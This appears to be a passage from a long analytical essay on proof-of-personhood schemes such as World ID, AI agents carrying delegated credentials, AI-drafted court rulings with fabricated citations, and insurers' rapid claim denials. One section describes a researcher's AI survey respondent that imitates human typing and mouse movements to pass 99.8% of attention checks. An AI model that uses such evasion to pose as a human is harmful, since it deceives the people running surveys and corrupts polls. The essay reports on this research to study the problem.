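The function F always gives the same code for the same three inputs, but changing any of them gives a code that looks unrelated. If Ana tries to open two accounts on a dating site, both attempts produce the same code, so the site refuses the second. When she joins a survey panel, the panel receives a different code, so the two companies can't use the codes to find out that they share a customer.

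Each service decides what counts as one action. IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, gives the example of a service that includes the date in its definition of an action, which limits each user to one active session a day. A survey panel that used this rule for new accounts would let the same person join again every day.

World replaced the original design in April 2026. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that the credential now belongs to an account instead of a single device, so people can use several devices and recover their World ID if they lose a device.

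### Identity documents and vouching

Porcelli's proposal would use government identity documents instead of irises. EU member states must offer residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026, and each state must make the identification data in it unique to one person. An issuer would check the wallet and sign a limited number of tokens, which the holder could then spend at websites. The issuer would use a blind signature, which works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature reaches the token inside, but the issuer never sees the token and can't recognise it later.

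This avoids a new collection of biometric data, but today's wallets don't support the limit, so a user can create several pseudonyms for the same issuer and collect a fresh set of tokens with each. A state that ran the issuer would also know who had enrolled, though not which sites they visited. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people worldwide have no official identification.

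Other schemes rely on people who know each other. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) cites BrightID, which uses a map of social connections, and Proof of Humanity, in which people vouch for one another. A fraudster can create 10,000 accounts that all vouch for each other, but has to deceive or pay a real person for every link to the genuine part of the network.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes how the defences SybilGuard and SybilRank exploit this weakness. They start from trusted accounts and follow short chains of random links. If one in 1,000 links from a genuine account leads to a fake one, a chain of ten links reaches the fakes only about 1% of the time. The method fails at the edges of the network, where genuine newcomers also have few links.

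The computer scientist John Douceur showed that no system can prevent Sybil attacks under realistic conditions unless a central authority vouches for identities. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) combines a trusted authority with vouching by people who know the holder. The authority issues a personhood credential, which attests that the holder is unique, and the acquaintances issue relationship credentials, which record reputation and real-world dealings. With a zero-knowledge proof, a researcher could show that she is a unique member of a university and that three colleagues have vouched for her, without naming anyone.

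Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* says a company, a university or a community could issue the credential. Such a credential would show only that the holder is unique among the issuer's own members. Relationship credentials provide information that an iris scan can't, such as whether colleagues trust someone, but the cryptography can't detect a colleague who is paid to vouch for someone.

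### World ID in late 2026

World says it has verified about 18 million people, a figure Porcelli cites. That is three times the July 2024 figure, but only about 0.2% of the world's population. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) explains that people can use the app without visiting an Orb, but then get only weaker proofs. One of these, Proof of Presence, uses a quick phone check. A service that accepts it can't rely on the Orb's check for duplicates.

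World names Docusign, Okta, Tinder, Vercel and Zoom as partners. Torpey reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026) that World's Zoom product became generally available to business customers on 18 October 2026. The software compares the photograph from the Orb, a new selfie and the video from the call. If all three match, a badge appears beside the participant's picture. The badge stays active on the account for 24 hours by default, but an employer can extend this to 30 days, so the check behind it may be weeks old.

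On the same day, World presented a set of tools for banks. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) says the tools combine liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents. World named no bank as a customer. Several financial firms are trying the Zoom badge, but this is weak evidence of independent demand. One of the firms, Pantera Capital, had bought WLD, and so had the crypto arm of another, Bain Capital.

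Regulators have objected mostly to how World recruits people. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country, because World had induced people to consent by offering them WLD. The Philippine privacy regulator issued a cease-and-desist order that October for a similar reason. World could meet this objection if it stopped paying people to enrol. But Hong Kong's privacy commissioner objected to the scanning itself, and in May 2024 ordered World to stop after finding its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".

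Deleting data also conflicts with limiting each person to one credential. If nobody retains any trace of an iris code, its owner can enrol again and receive a credential that produces new nullifiers, so a service that had banned this person would not recognise them. Adler and colleagues suggest a "right to be forgotten" for people who lose trust in an issuer, but warn that a system that reissues credentials too easily may fail to enforce its limit.

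### Sold, rented and lent credentials

*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the guarantees of World ID and similar schemes hold only if people can't resell or share their credentials. An earlier scheme, Idena, made members take tests at the same time so that nobody could take more than one. But according to Porcelli, people passed the test and then rented out their keys. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service doesn't limit how often one credential can verify an account. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs.

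Porcelli argues that people can rent out only their own places on a site, so an attacker who wants 1,000 accounts on a site that allows one per person has to find 1,000 people. Whether this limit is enough protection depends on the size of the attack. If holders charge $2 each, a million accounts cost $2 million, but the 31 answers that reverse a close poll cost $62. People who never meant to answer the poll also lose nothing by renting out their place in it.

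One remedy is to check regularly that the original holder is still using the credential. World does this by comparing a live selfie with the photograph from the Orb. The check should stop someone who has stolen or bought a phone, but neither it nor an expiry date would stop an owner who keeps helping the buyer, for example by looking into the camera whenever the buyer needs it.

Adler and colleagues also want holders to be able to cancel or recover a lost credential easily. Buyers would then pay less for a credential, because the seller could reclaim it after being paid. Services can also suspend a credential they find being used for abuse, so sellers risk losing their own access. This risk deters sellers on a site they use every day, but hardly at all on other sites.

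### Passing the proof to an AI agent

Even a credential that nobody can sell shows only that a real person took part, not that the person did the thinking. Porcelli accepts this limit for websites too, since a person may vouch for a page that a machine wrote.

World's AgentKit lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an AI agent, a program that can browse, buy and fill in forms by itself. The agent can then prove that a unique person is behind it without revealing who, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that any verified individual can now set this up with agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

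This defeats the purpose of a proof of personhood only if it was meant to keep AI out. World argues that the number of agents can grow without limit, while the number of people can't. If a concert allows four tickets per person, a buyer with 500 agents still gets four. This is a good defence for tickets, free trials and spam, where the concern is how much one person takes. An exam or a peer review requires the person's own thought, which a per-person limit doesn't ensure.

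Supporters also argue that delegation makes someone accountable for what the agent does. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more demanding version of delegation that would let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular user, and that this user has authorised the action. The system extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that people already use, for example, to give an app access to their calendar.

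The user would sign a digital credential that identifies the agent and lists what it may do. For example, an agent booking a holiday could have permission to buy a flight from certain sites up to a fixed price, without seeing the credit card number. The service could refuse anything outside those limits. If something went wrong, an investigator could follow the records back to the person who gave permission.

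How accountable that person is depends on whether anyone can identify them. World ID keeps its holders anonymous, so a service can ban the person behind a harmful agent but can't tell the victim whom to sue. Adler and colleagues concede that a personhood credential alone doesn't make the person identifiable, which most proposals for legal liability require. South and colleagues link the agent to its user's digital identity, which could range from an email account to a verified legal identity. Stronger forms of identity make a lawsuit possible but give up much of the anonymity that personhood credentials were meant to protect.

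Both systems work well for people willing to disclose that they are using an agent. Someone who wants to hide AI use can leave the agent unregistered, copy its answer and submit it under their own proof. Adler and colleagues describe a mechanism that might discourage some kinds of concealment. If trustworthy people can easily show that they stand behind their agents, others will distrust agents without such proof, so users will have a reason to provide it. The same pressure can't expose hidden AI assistance, because honest writers have no credential showing that they worked without AI, and even a typing record can't prove that they did.

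### Fake respondents and real workers

A proof of personhood could keep AI respondents out of online surveys, but it would not stop real people from using AI to write their answers. The political scientist Sean Westwood demonstrated the first problem in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (PNAS, 2025). Westwood built an AI respondent that took on an invented person's age, education and politics and answered consistently with them. It imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and typed its answers one key at a time, with errors and corrections.

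Survey companies use attention checks to catch people who aren't reading, for example by telling them to choose a particular answer. The AI respondent passed 99.8% of them and cost about five cents per survey. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers, depending on the poll, would have been enough to change the apparent leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

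A personhood proof would make it harder to fill a poll with AI-generated answers, because each fake answer would need a different person's credential. An attacker couldn't get around this limit with a better model or more convincing typing errors. But a poll that accepted only World ID would exclude nearly everyone, and people who have visited an Orb are unlikely to be typical voters. Credentials based on government documents would exclude fewer people.

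A proof of personhood can't show whether a real person used AI to do their work, which is a problem in crowd work. On platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, people do small tasks for pay, often for researchers who want human judgements or writing. In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had 44 of these workers summarise medical abstracts for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers recorded keystrokes to see who pasted text and trained a classifier to recognise AI summaries. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

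The sample was small and the classifier could make mistakes, but later work supports the finding. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of participants recruited through the research platform Prolific admitted using a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The workers and participants in these studies could all have been real people with one account each, in which case they would all have passed an iris scan.

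The two kinds of AI answer also distort a survey differently. An attacker chooses which way the fake answers lean, so a few dozen can reverse a close poll. Workers who use AI to save time have no common aim, but their answers may all come from the same few models. Zhang and colleagues found that AI-written answers resembled each other more than human ones did, so a survey containing many of them may overstate how much people agree, even if each person can respond only once.

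In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues tested simple ways to discourage crowd workers from using language models. About 30% of workers used one when the instructions didn't mention it. Asking them not to and disabling copy and paste cut that share by about half. A researcher who needs a stronger guarantee could interview people in person, but each answer would cost much more.

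## Court rulings drafted with AI

A litigant can tell without a proof of personhood that the judge is a real person, but can't see whether the judge worked through the case or signed a text that a model had largely written. The best-documented examples of AI drafting are two US federal rulings from the summer of 2025, because the judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, later described in letters how their staff had used AI.

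### The Neals and Wingate orders

Neals had refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Wingate had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges.

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the order | 30 June 2025 | 20 July 2025 |
| Who used AI | a law school intern | a law clerk |
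| Tool | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
| Purpose, according to the judge | legal research | drafting, by summarising the public court file |
| Who reported the errors | the defendants' lawyers, after 22 days | the state's lawyers, after two days |

Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors in letters to both judges that October. According to the letter to Neals (Grassley, 2025), the defendants' lawyers had complained that the CorMedix ruling contained two statements falsely attributed to their clients, quotations that don't appear in the decisions cited, and descriptions of courts refusing to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed. The last error was especially damaging because the defendants were asking for dismissal.

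Wingate's order named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case and two defendants who had not been sued. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the order also quoted four phrases that aren't in the Mississippi law, including "critical race theory", and cited declarations from four people who don't appear in the record.

Neals withdrew the ruling the day after the complaint, saying he had entered it in error. His new opinion in August again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Grassley wrote that the new opinion didn't mention the withdrawn version, but Neals (2025) quotes a footnote that does. In the footnote, the court says only that it had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft, without mentioning AI.

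Wingate replaced his order with a corrected version that carried the original date, and removed the first one from the public docket. When the state asked him to restore it, he refused, called the errors "clerical" and wrote that no further explanation was warranted. In a letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) contrasted this with another case assigned to him, in which a lawyer suspected of citing invented authorities had to explain under oath how it happened. Wingate (2025) later explained that "clerical" meant a failure to check facts rather than a mistake in the legal reasoning.

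Both judges say in their letters that staff posted an early draft before the usual review, but neither says whether he had read it. Neals's account also doesn't explain the invented statements attributed to the defendants, which a search for legal precedents wouldn't normally produce.

The two judges then adopted different rules. Neals already had an unwritten ban on using generative AI to research or draft opinions, and he put it in writing. The intern had broken both that ban and the law school's, so a clearer ban may not stop the next intern. Wingate's letter doesn't mention a ban. A second clerk now reviews every draft before it reaches him, and staff print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. These checks should catch invented cases, whether a person or an AI invented them, but they will also remove the kind of error that exposed the AI use.

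On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, threw out a later injunction Wingate had issued in the case and ordered the district to assign another judge. Robinson (2026) explains in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the majority relied on both the fabrications and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent, so AI wasn't the only reason. The court imposed no sanction.

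### Caught by the losing side

In both cases the losing side found the errors. It had a strong motive to look, and some of the errors were easy for it to recognise because CorMedix's lawyers knew what their clients had said and Mississippi's lawyers knew who was suing the state. An invented precedent is easier to overlook. Wingate's corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that doesn't exist. According to Robinson, the news site Mississippi Today had questioned this in July 2025, but the citation was still in the order when the appeals court heard the case 13 months later.

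The errors raised suspicion of AI use, and the judges' own statements confirmed it. The Fifth Circuit relied on Wingate's explanation of how the fabrications arose. If the drafts had been accurate, the losing side could have complained only about the result, and nobody would have asked how the judges' staff wrote them.

How long this clue will last depends partly on how often models make things up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them hard factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

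Astra's 59% is the share of questions it guesses on among those it doesn't answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong about 18% of the time. With the same accuracy and a rate of 4%, it would be wrong about 1% of the time. The test also doesn't cover drafting rulings, where a model may be able to look cases up. Still, the chance of a telltale error depends on which model a clerk uses, because some of the strongest models guess when they don't have the correct answer, while others nearly always decline.

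Even rare errors add up in a long ruling, as false flags do over many essays. If errors are independent, a ruling with 30 citations has a 79% chance of containing at least one false citation when the model gets 5% of citations wrong, a 14% chance at 0.5%, and a 3% chance at 0.1%. After the judges' letters became public, Perplexity told FedScoop that its tool had been "1.84% inaccurate" that day (*Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*). The company didn't explain what it was measuring, but if that were the error rate per citation, about 43% of rulings with 30 citations would contain at least one false citation.

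A ruling with no false citations is weak evidence that nobody used AI. Suppose a model drafted 10% of rulings, 14% of those contain a false citation, and human drafts never do. A reader who checks every citation and finds no error should lower the probability that a model drafted the ruling only from 10% to about 8.7%. Software that looks up each cited case weakens the evidence further, because it can remove invented cases whichever model wrote the draft. Incorrect descriptions of real cases are harder to remove, but human clerks make that mistake too.

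### Lawyers answer for the error, whatever caused it

Courts have mostly avoided having to prove that lawyers used AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. A filing that relies on an invented case fails this requirement, whether ChatGPT or the lawyer invented it.

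In a February 2026 opinion by Chief Judge Elrod (2026), the Fifth Circuit applied the same principle to a brief with unsupported quotations and citations. According to 1910 and Beyond's *The Tariff Menace*, the court concluded that the lawyer had used AI for much or all of the brief, had not checked it, and had answered evasively when asked. It fined her $2,500 and said its existing powers made a special rule for AI unnecessary. Judge Jerry Smith sat on that panel and later wrote the opinion removing Wingate, who had also declined at first to explain himself, from the Mississippi case.

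Other penalties have been heavier. A New York judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). A Massachusetts judge barred a lawyer from a case and made him pay costs of up to $10,000 (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal (The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

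There is no official count of such cases. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) says it knows of them only anecdotally and publishes national sanctions figures only for bankruptcy. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps an unofficial worldwide database of decisions about material invented by AI, which held several hundred by the end of 2025. The database can't show how common AI use is, because it leaves out accurate AI-written briefs and its count can rise when more lawyers use AI or when more opponents check citations.

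This form of liability still depends on someone checking. In June 2026 a judge removed lawyers on both sides of one case over their use of AI, according to *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026). If neither side reads the other's citations carefully, only the judge and clerks are left to check them.

A lawyer's accurate AI-written brief does much less harm than a ruling the judge hasn't examined. The lawyer's task is to give the court a good argument, and the judge, whose job is to test that argument, can do so without knowing who wrote it. Punishing false citations is therefore a fairly complete remedy for lawyers, but for judges it misses the most important failure, signing a correct-looking ruling without having considered the case.

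### What judges say about their own use

In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 responded. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that 61.6% of respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, and about 22% did so weekly or daily. The most common task was legal research, at 30%. Only 1.8% used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents that go into the case file, and the same share said they used it to "make decisions".

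The 1.8% figure represents two of 112 judges, so the true share could plausibly be from 0.2% to about 6%, or between a handful and roughly 110 of the 1,738 judges in the population. The judges who answered may also differ from the nearly four in five who didn't, and a judge who lets a model write rulings has an obvious reason not to say so, even anonymously. The answers also depended on the question. When asked about tasks, 50.9% said they didn't use AI in their work, but when asked about named tools, 38.4% said they never used any of them.

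The survey is even less informative about staff, because judges can report only what they know. One wrote that they weren't certain whether their staff used any type of AI. Before the CorMedix complaint, Neals could have answered in good faith that nobody in his chambers used it. About a fifth of the judges formally prohibit AI use in their chambers, a third permit or encourage it, and a quarter have no official policy. Another judge described a clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the AI cited were fake. The clerk could see at once that the AI's memo was worthless, having already done the work.

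### The comparison with law clerks

The best argument that AI drafting takes nothing away from a ruling is that judges already sign opinions drafted by law clerks. Most clerks are recent law graduates who work for a judge for a year or two, and for decades they have written first drafts of many federal opinions. The judge tells the clerk which way the case should go, edits the draft and signs it. The parties never learn which sentences the judge wrote. If this is acceptable, the argument goes, a model's draft should be too, provided it is at least as accurate and the judge who signs it remains answerable.

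US law allows judges to use drafts from people less impartial than a clerk. Trial judges sometimes adopt findings written by the winning side's lawyers, who, unlike an AI model, have a client in the case. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticised judges who copy such findings word for word, but held that the findings still count as the judge's own.

The two withdrawn orders also give this argument some support. Neals reached the same result in his new opinion. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) quotes the lawyer who defended Wingate's injunction on appeal as telling the judges that it was "not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order. That may well be right, but an unchanged result doesn't distinguish a judge who had decided beforehand from one who didn't want to reverse a published ruling, since we would expect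 it from both.

The opposing argument is that writing the reasons is part of deciding. A conclusion can seem obvious until a judge has to justify it step by step and finds that one of the steps fails. American judges say that such an opinion "won't write", and a judge who discovers this may change the result. A model will usually produce fluent reasons for whichever result the judge requests, so a judge who drafts with one may never notice the step that fails.

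Taken literally, this argument would also condemn jury verdicts, which come without reasons, the many rulings that judges give orally within minutes of hearing the parties, and every opinion that a clerk drafted. But a clerk who drafts an opinion has legal training, has at least tried to make the reasons work, has usually read the record, and can tell the judge that the case should come out the other way. The judge can also ask the clerk why the draft relies on one precedent and ignores another. If the clerk has a model write the draft, all of these safeguards can disappear without the judge noticing. Something like this seems to have happened in Mississippi, where a clerk used Perplexity to summarise the court file. When clerks use AI this way, a judge who reviews a draft lightly because a trusted clerk wrote it is relying on work that the clerk may not have done.

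Different clerks have different blind spots, but if many chambers use the same AI model to draft rulings, they may all misread a statute in the same way. An appeals court that uses the same model may fail to notice the error.

A judge remains answerable for a ruling drafted with AI, but this is less of a safeguard than it seems. Wingate had to answer for his order because it contained visible fabrications. If a draft is accurate, the losing party has almost no way to find out whether the judge spent a day on it or a minute. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a dispute over livestock market rates, the Supreme Court said that the Secretary of Agriculture should never have had to testify about how he reached his decision. It compared him to a judge, whose mental processes nobody may examine in this way. The rule protects judges from harassment by losing parties. It also means that a judge's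 signature assigns responsibility for a ruling but gives little evidence that the judge considered it.

A ruling drafted by a clerk can still be the judge's own, and so can one drafted with AI. But before AI, a competent draft took a trained person days to write, which gave some assurance that at least one such person had worked through the case. AI removes that assurance, and a judge's signature doesn't replace it. A judge could restore part of it by writing down the result and the main reasons before seeing any draft, much as ICLR asks its reviewers for their unpolished report. Outsiders would still have to trust that the judge had done so.

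### Guidance, and who gets told

The US federal courts' interim guidance, issued on 31 July 2025, advises against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that users independently verify everything a model produces and reminds them that they are accountable for it. On disclosure, it recommends only that users consider whether to tell anyone they used AI, and whom. The Administrative Office describes these recommendations as "suggestions".

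Judges in England and Wales have had guidance on AI since December 2023. The October 2025 version makes them personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. It lists summarising long documents as a potentially useful task for AI but recommends against using AI for legal analysis, or for research the judge can't verify independently. It doesn't generally require judges to disclose how they prepared a judgment, so a judge who follows it can use AI without telling the parties.

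In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a dispute over which documents the tax authority had to hand over, the tax tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used AI to summarise the papers. He wrote that he had checked the summaries himself and had not used AI for legal research. He considered the case suitable because he was deciding it on the papers and did not have to assess whether a witness was telling the truth. His disclosure gave the parties something specific to challenge, for example if a summary had left out their best point, but they had only his word that he had checked the summaries.

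In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered whether using AI makes a ruling invalid. A judge had ordered a health insurer to cover an autistic child's treatment costs, and had included ChatGPT's answers to legal questions in the ruling. The court upheld this use because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting ChatGPT, so the tool hadn't replaced the judge's reasoning. The court also called for judges to disclose such use and verify the output, and told the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines.

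The Colombian court was right to test whether the judge decided before consulting a model, since a judge who does so has clearly exercised judgement. But the order of events is hard to prove. The judge in that case had been open about using ChatGPT, and the court could examine the text of the ruling, but a judge who asked ChatGPT for the answer first and wrote the reasons afterwards could produce the same text.

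Even a judge who uses AI openly can do little to settle doubts about its role in his rulings, as a dispute in Texas shows. Judge Xavier Rodriguez, a co-author of the Northwestern survey, had told the Wall Street Journal about trying out AI on a case involving Texas election law. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit decided *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, an appeal from one of his rulings. In a footnote, it said it was uncertain whether the interview concerned this case and warned that the public must not get the impression that judges outsource their judgement. *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces the footnote.

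Zeller (2026), in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, objects that the newspaper had clearly reported that Rodriguez and his clerks spent ten months on a 140-page opinion before he ran the same evidence through an AI tool to compare the results. Zeller is a lawyer for a company that sells AI security products, but the objection is fair if the newspaper's account is accurate. However, that account came from Rodriguez, and the parties couldn't inspect his drafts to confirm it. A judge who quietly signed an accurate AI draft would not have attracted the suspicion that Rodriguez did by talking openly about his experiment.

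## Laws that require a human to decide

US judges rarely have to explain how they reached a decision, but health insurers have less protection from scrutiny. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. These doctors work on company computers that can record how many claims they handle and how fast, so reporters and courts can sometimes find out how much reviewing the doctors did.

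### 1.2 seconds per denial

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had used for more than a decade. Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it would pay for certain tests and treatments, and software compared each bill with the list. If the codes didn't match, the claim went to one of Cigna's doctors for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

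Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time. One minute per claim would have taken about 5,000 hours.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the denial counts for individual doctors independently suggest that reviews were very brief. According to a company scorecard, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, so this doctor would have had about ten seconds per claim even with no other duties.

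One of this doctor's denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna called it medically unnecessary. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals are a poor way to measure how many denials are wrong.

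An ordinary review of a denial can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, and Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Properly reviewing each claim could easily have cost more than that. Requiring a doctor to look at every denial had protected patients partly because it was expensive, regardless of how carefully the doctor looked, and PxDx removed that protection.

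### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna (2023) said the reporting inaccurately portrayed a process that speeds up payments to doctors. In a longer reply, Cigna explains that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it denies nobody care because the review happens after treatment, and that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. A doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with a different diagnosis code. Cigna also says that PxDx only matches codes and does not use algorithms or AI, and in court Cigna (2025) denied that it is an "algorithm".

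The complaint concerns what doctors did with the other 6%, so the 94% figure doesn't rebut it. Cigna's better defence is in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their cases. Cigna argues that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. If a claim can be decided under the policy from the codes alone, a quick look may be enough. But then the doctor is checking paperwork, and it is doubtful that this is the medical judgement state laws require.

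Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits and removed half of the named plaintiffs from the case. He let the others pursue claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests, because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). That month the parties asked the court to extend the deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a whole class of patients to 29 October. The court had already set the trial for 30 November 2027, so unless the case ends early, a trial court will consider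 whether those reviews were adequate more than five years after the doctors signed the denials. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

A comparable case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the suit has survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information. Social media posts about the case often mention a 90% error rate, but in the complaint this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The few patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest, so the figure can't be the error rate for all denials.

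### What California and Arizona require

California already allowed only a physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, adds that no "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, although software may still approve it. Because the ban covers software tools of any kind, Cigna's argument about whether PxDx is an algorithm is irrelevant to future cases. The law applies to reviews both before and after treatment.

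The clinician must decide by considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, the patient's clinical history. A pair of codes seems too little information for this. When an insurer writes to the treating doctor about a denial, it must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, comes closer to regulating how the reviewer reaches a decision. A medical director must personally review each denial that rests on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. "Any other source" would include a nurse's summary or a chatbot's answer as well as the insurer's own software. But "solely" leaves a large gap, because a doctor who reads the recommendation, glances at the file and agrees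 has arguably relied on both.

State insurance laws also don't cover a large group of patients. Many US employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan, and federal law generally exempts these plans from state insurance regulation. A state can still set terms for its own employees' plans, as Connecticut did in September 2026 (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an overview of state and federal protections, reports that the use of AI in claims review is growing and that Congress is considering legislation on AI.

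### How California checks compliance

Two Californian regulators enforce SB 1120, and most of what they collect is written policies and statements from the companies themselves. The Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) oversees health plans. Its *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans* (2024) required each plan to explain whether it or its contractors used the software the law covers and for what, affirm that only a clinician would deny care, and file its updated review policies. The California Department of Insurance's *Instructions for Utilization Review Policies and Procedures Filings* similarly require insurers to revise any policy that conflicts with the law. These filings don't show whether clinicians review each case or simply approve denials the software recommends.

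Insurers must keep their software open to inspection by regulators, a requirement repeated in the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025). The DMHC can fine a health plan for each failure to comply, and a plan that wilfully violates the law commits a crime. The DMHC must also check compliance in its periodic surveys of each plan. In slides for dental plans, DMHC (2026) describes surveys every three years in which staff examine a statistical sample of case files and listen to calls.

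Sampling files should reveal denials by unqualified people, missing explanations and decisions that contradict the medical record. It is much less likely to reveal a doctor who agreed with the software without thinking, because the signature looks the same whether or not the doctor considered the case. Reasons that seemed specific to the patient used to be slightly better evidence of a real review, but a language model can now write a different paragraph for every patient. The inspector would need to know which records the doctor opened and for how long. SB 1120 sets maximum times for reaching a decision, normally five business days and 72 hours in urgent cases, but it sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require insurers to record how long one took.

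Some insurers already record how long their doctors take. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent on decisions and used the data to make them work faster. Debby Day, a Cigna doctor for nearly 15 years, kept finding mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, including a wrong body part and a wrong disease. In one request for a newborn's epilepsy evaluation, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient, and Day's correction almost certainly prevented a denial. Day said that in 2020 her bosses told her to speed up or risk losing her job. A regulator could use the same data to look for doctors who decide too quickly.

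### Europe's approach

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. If a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

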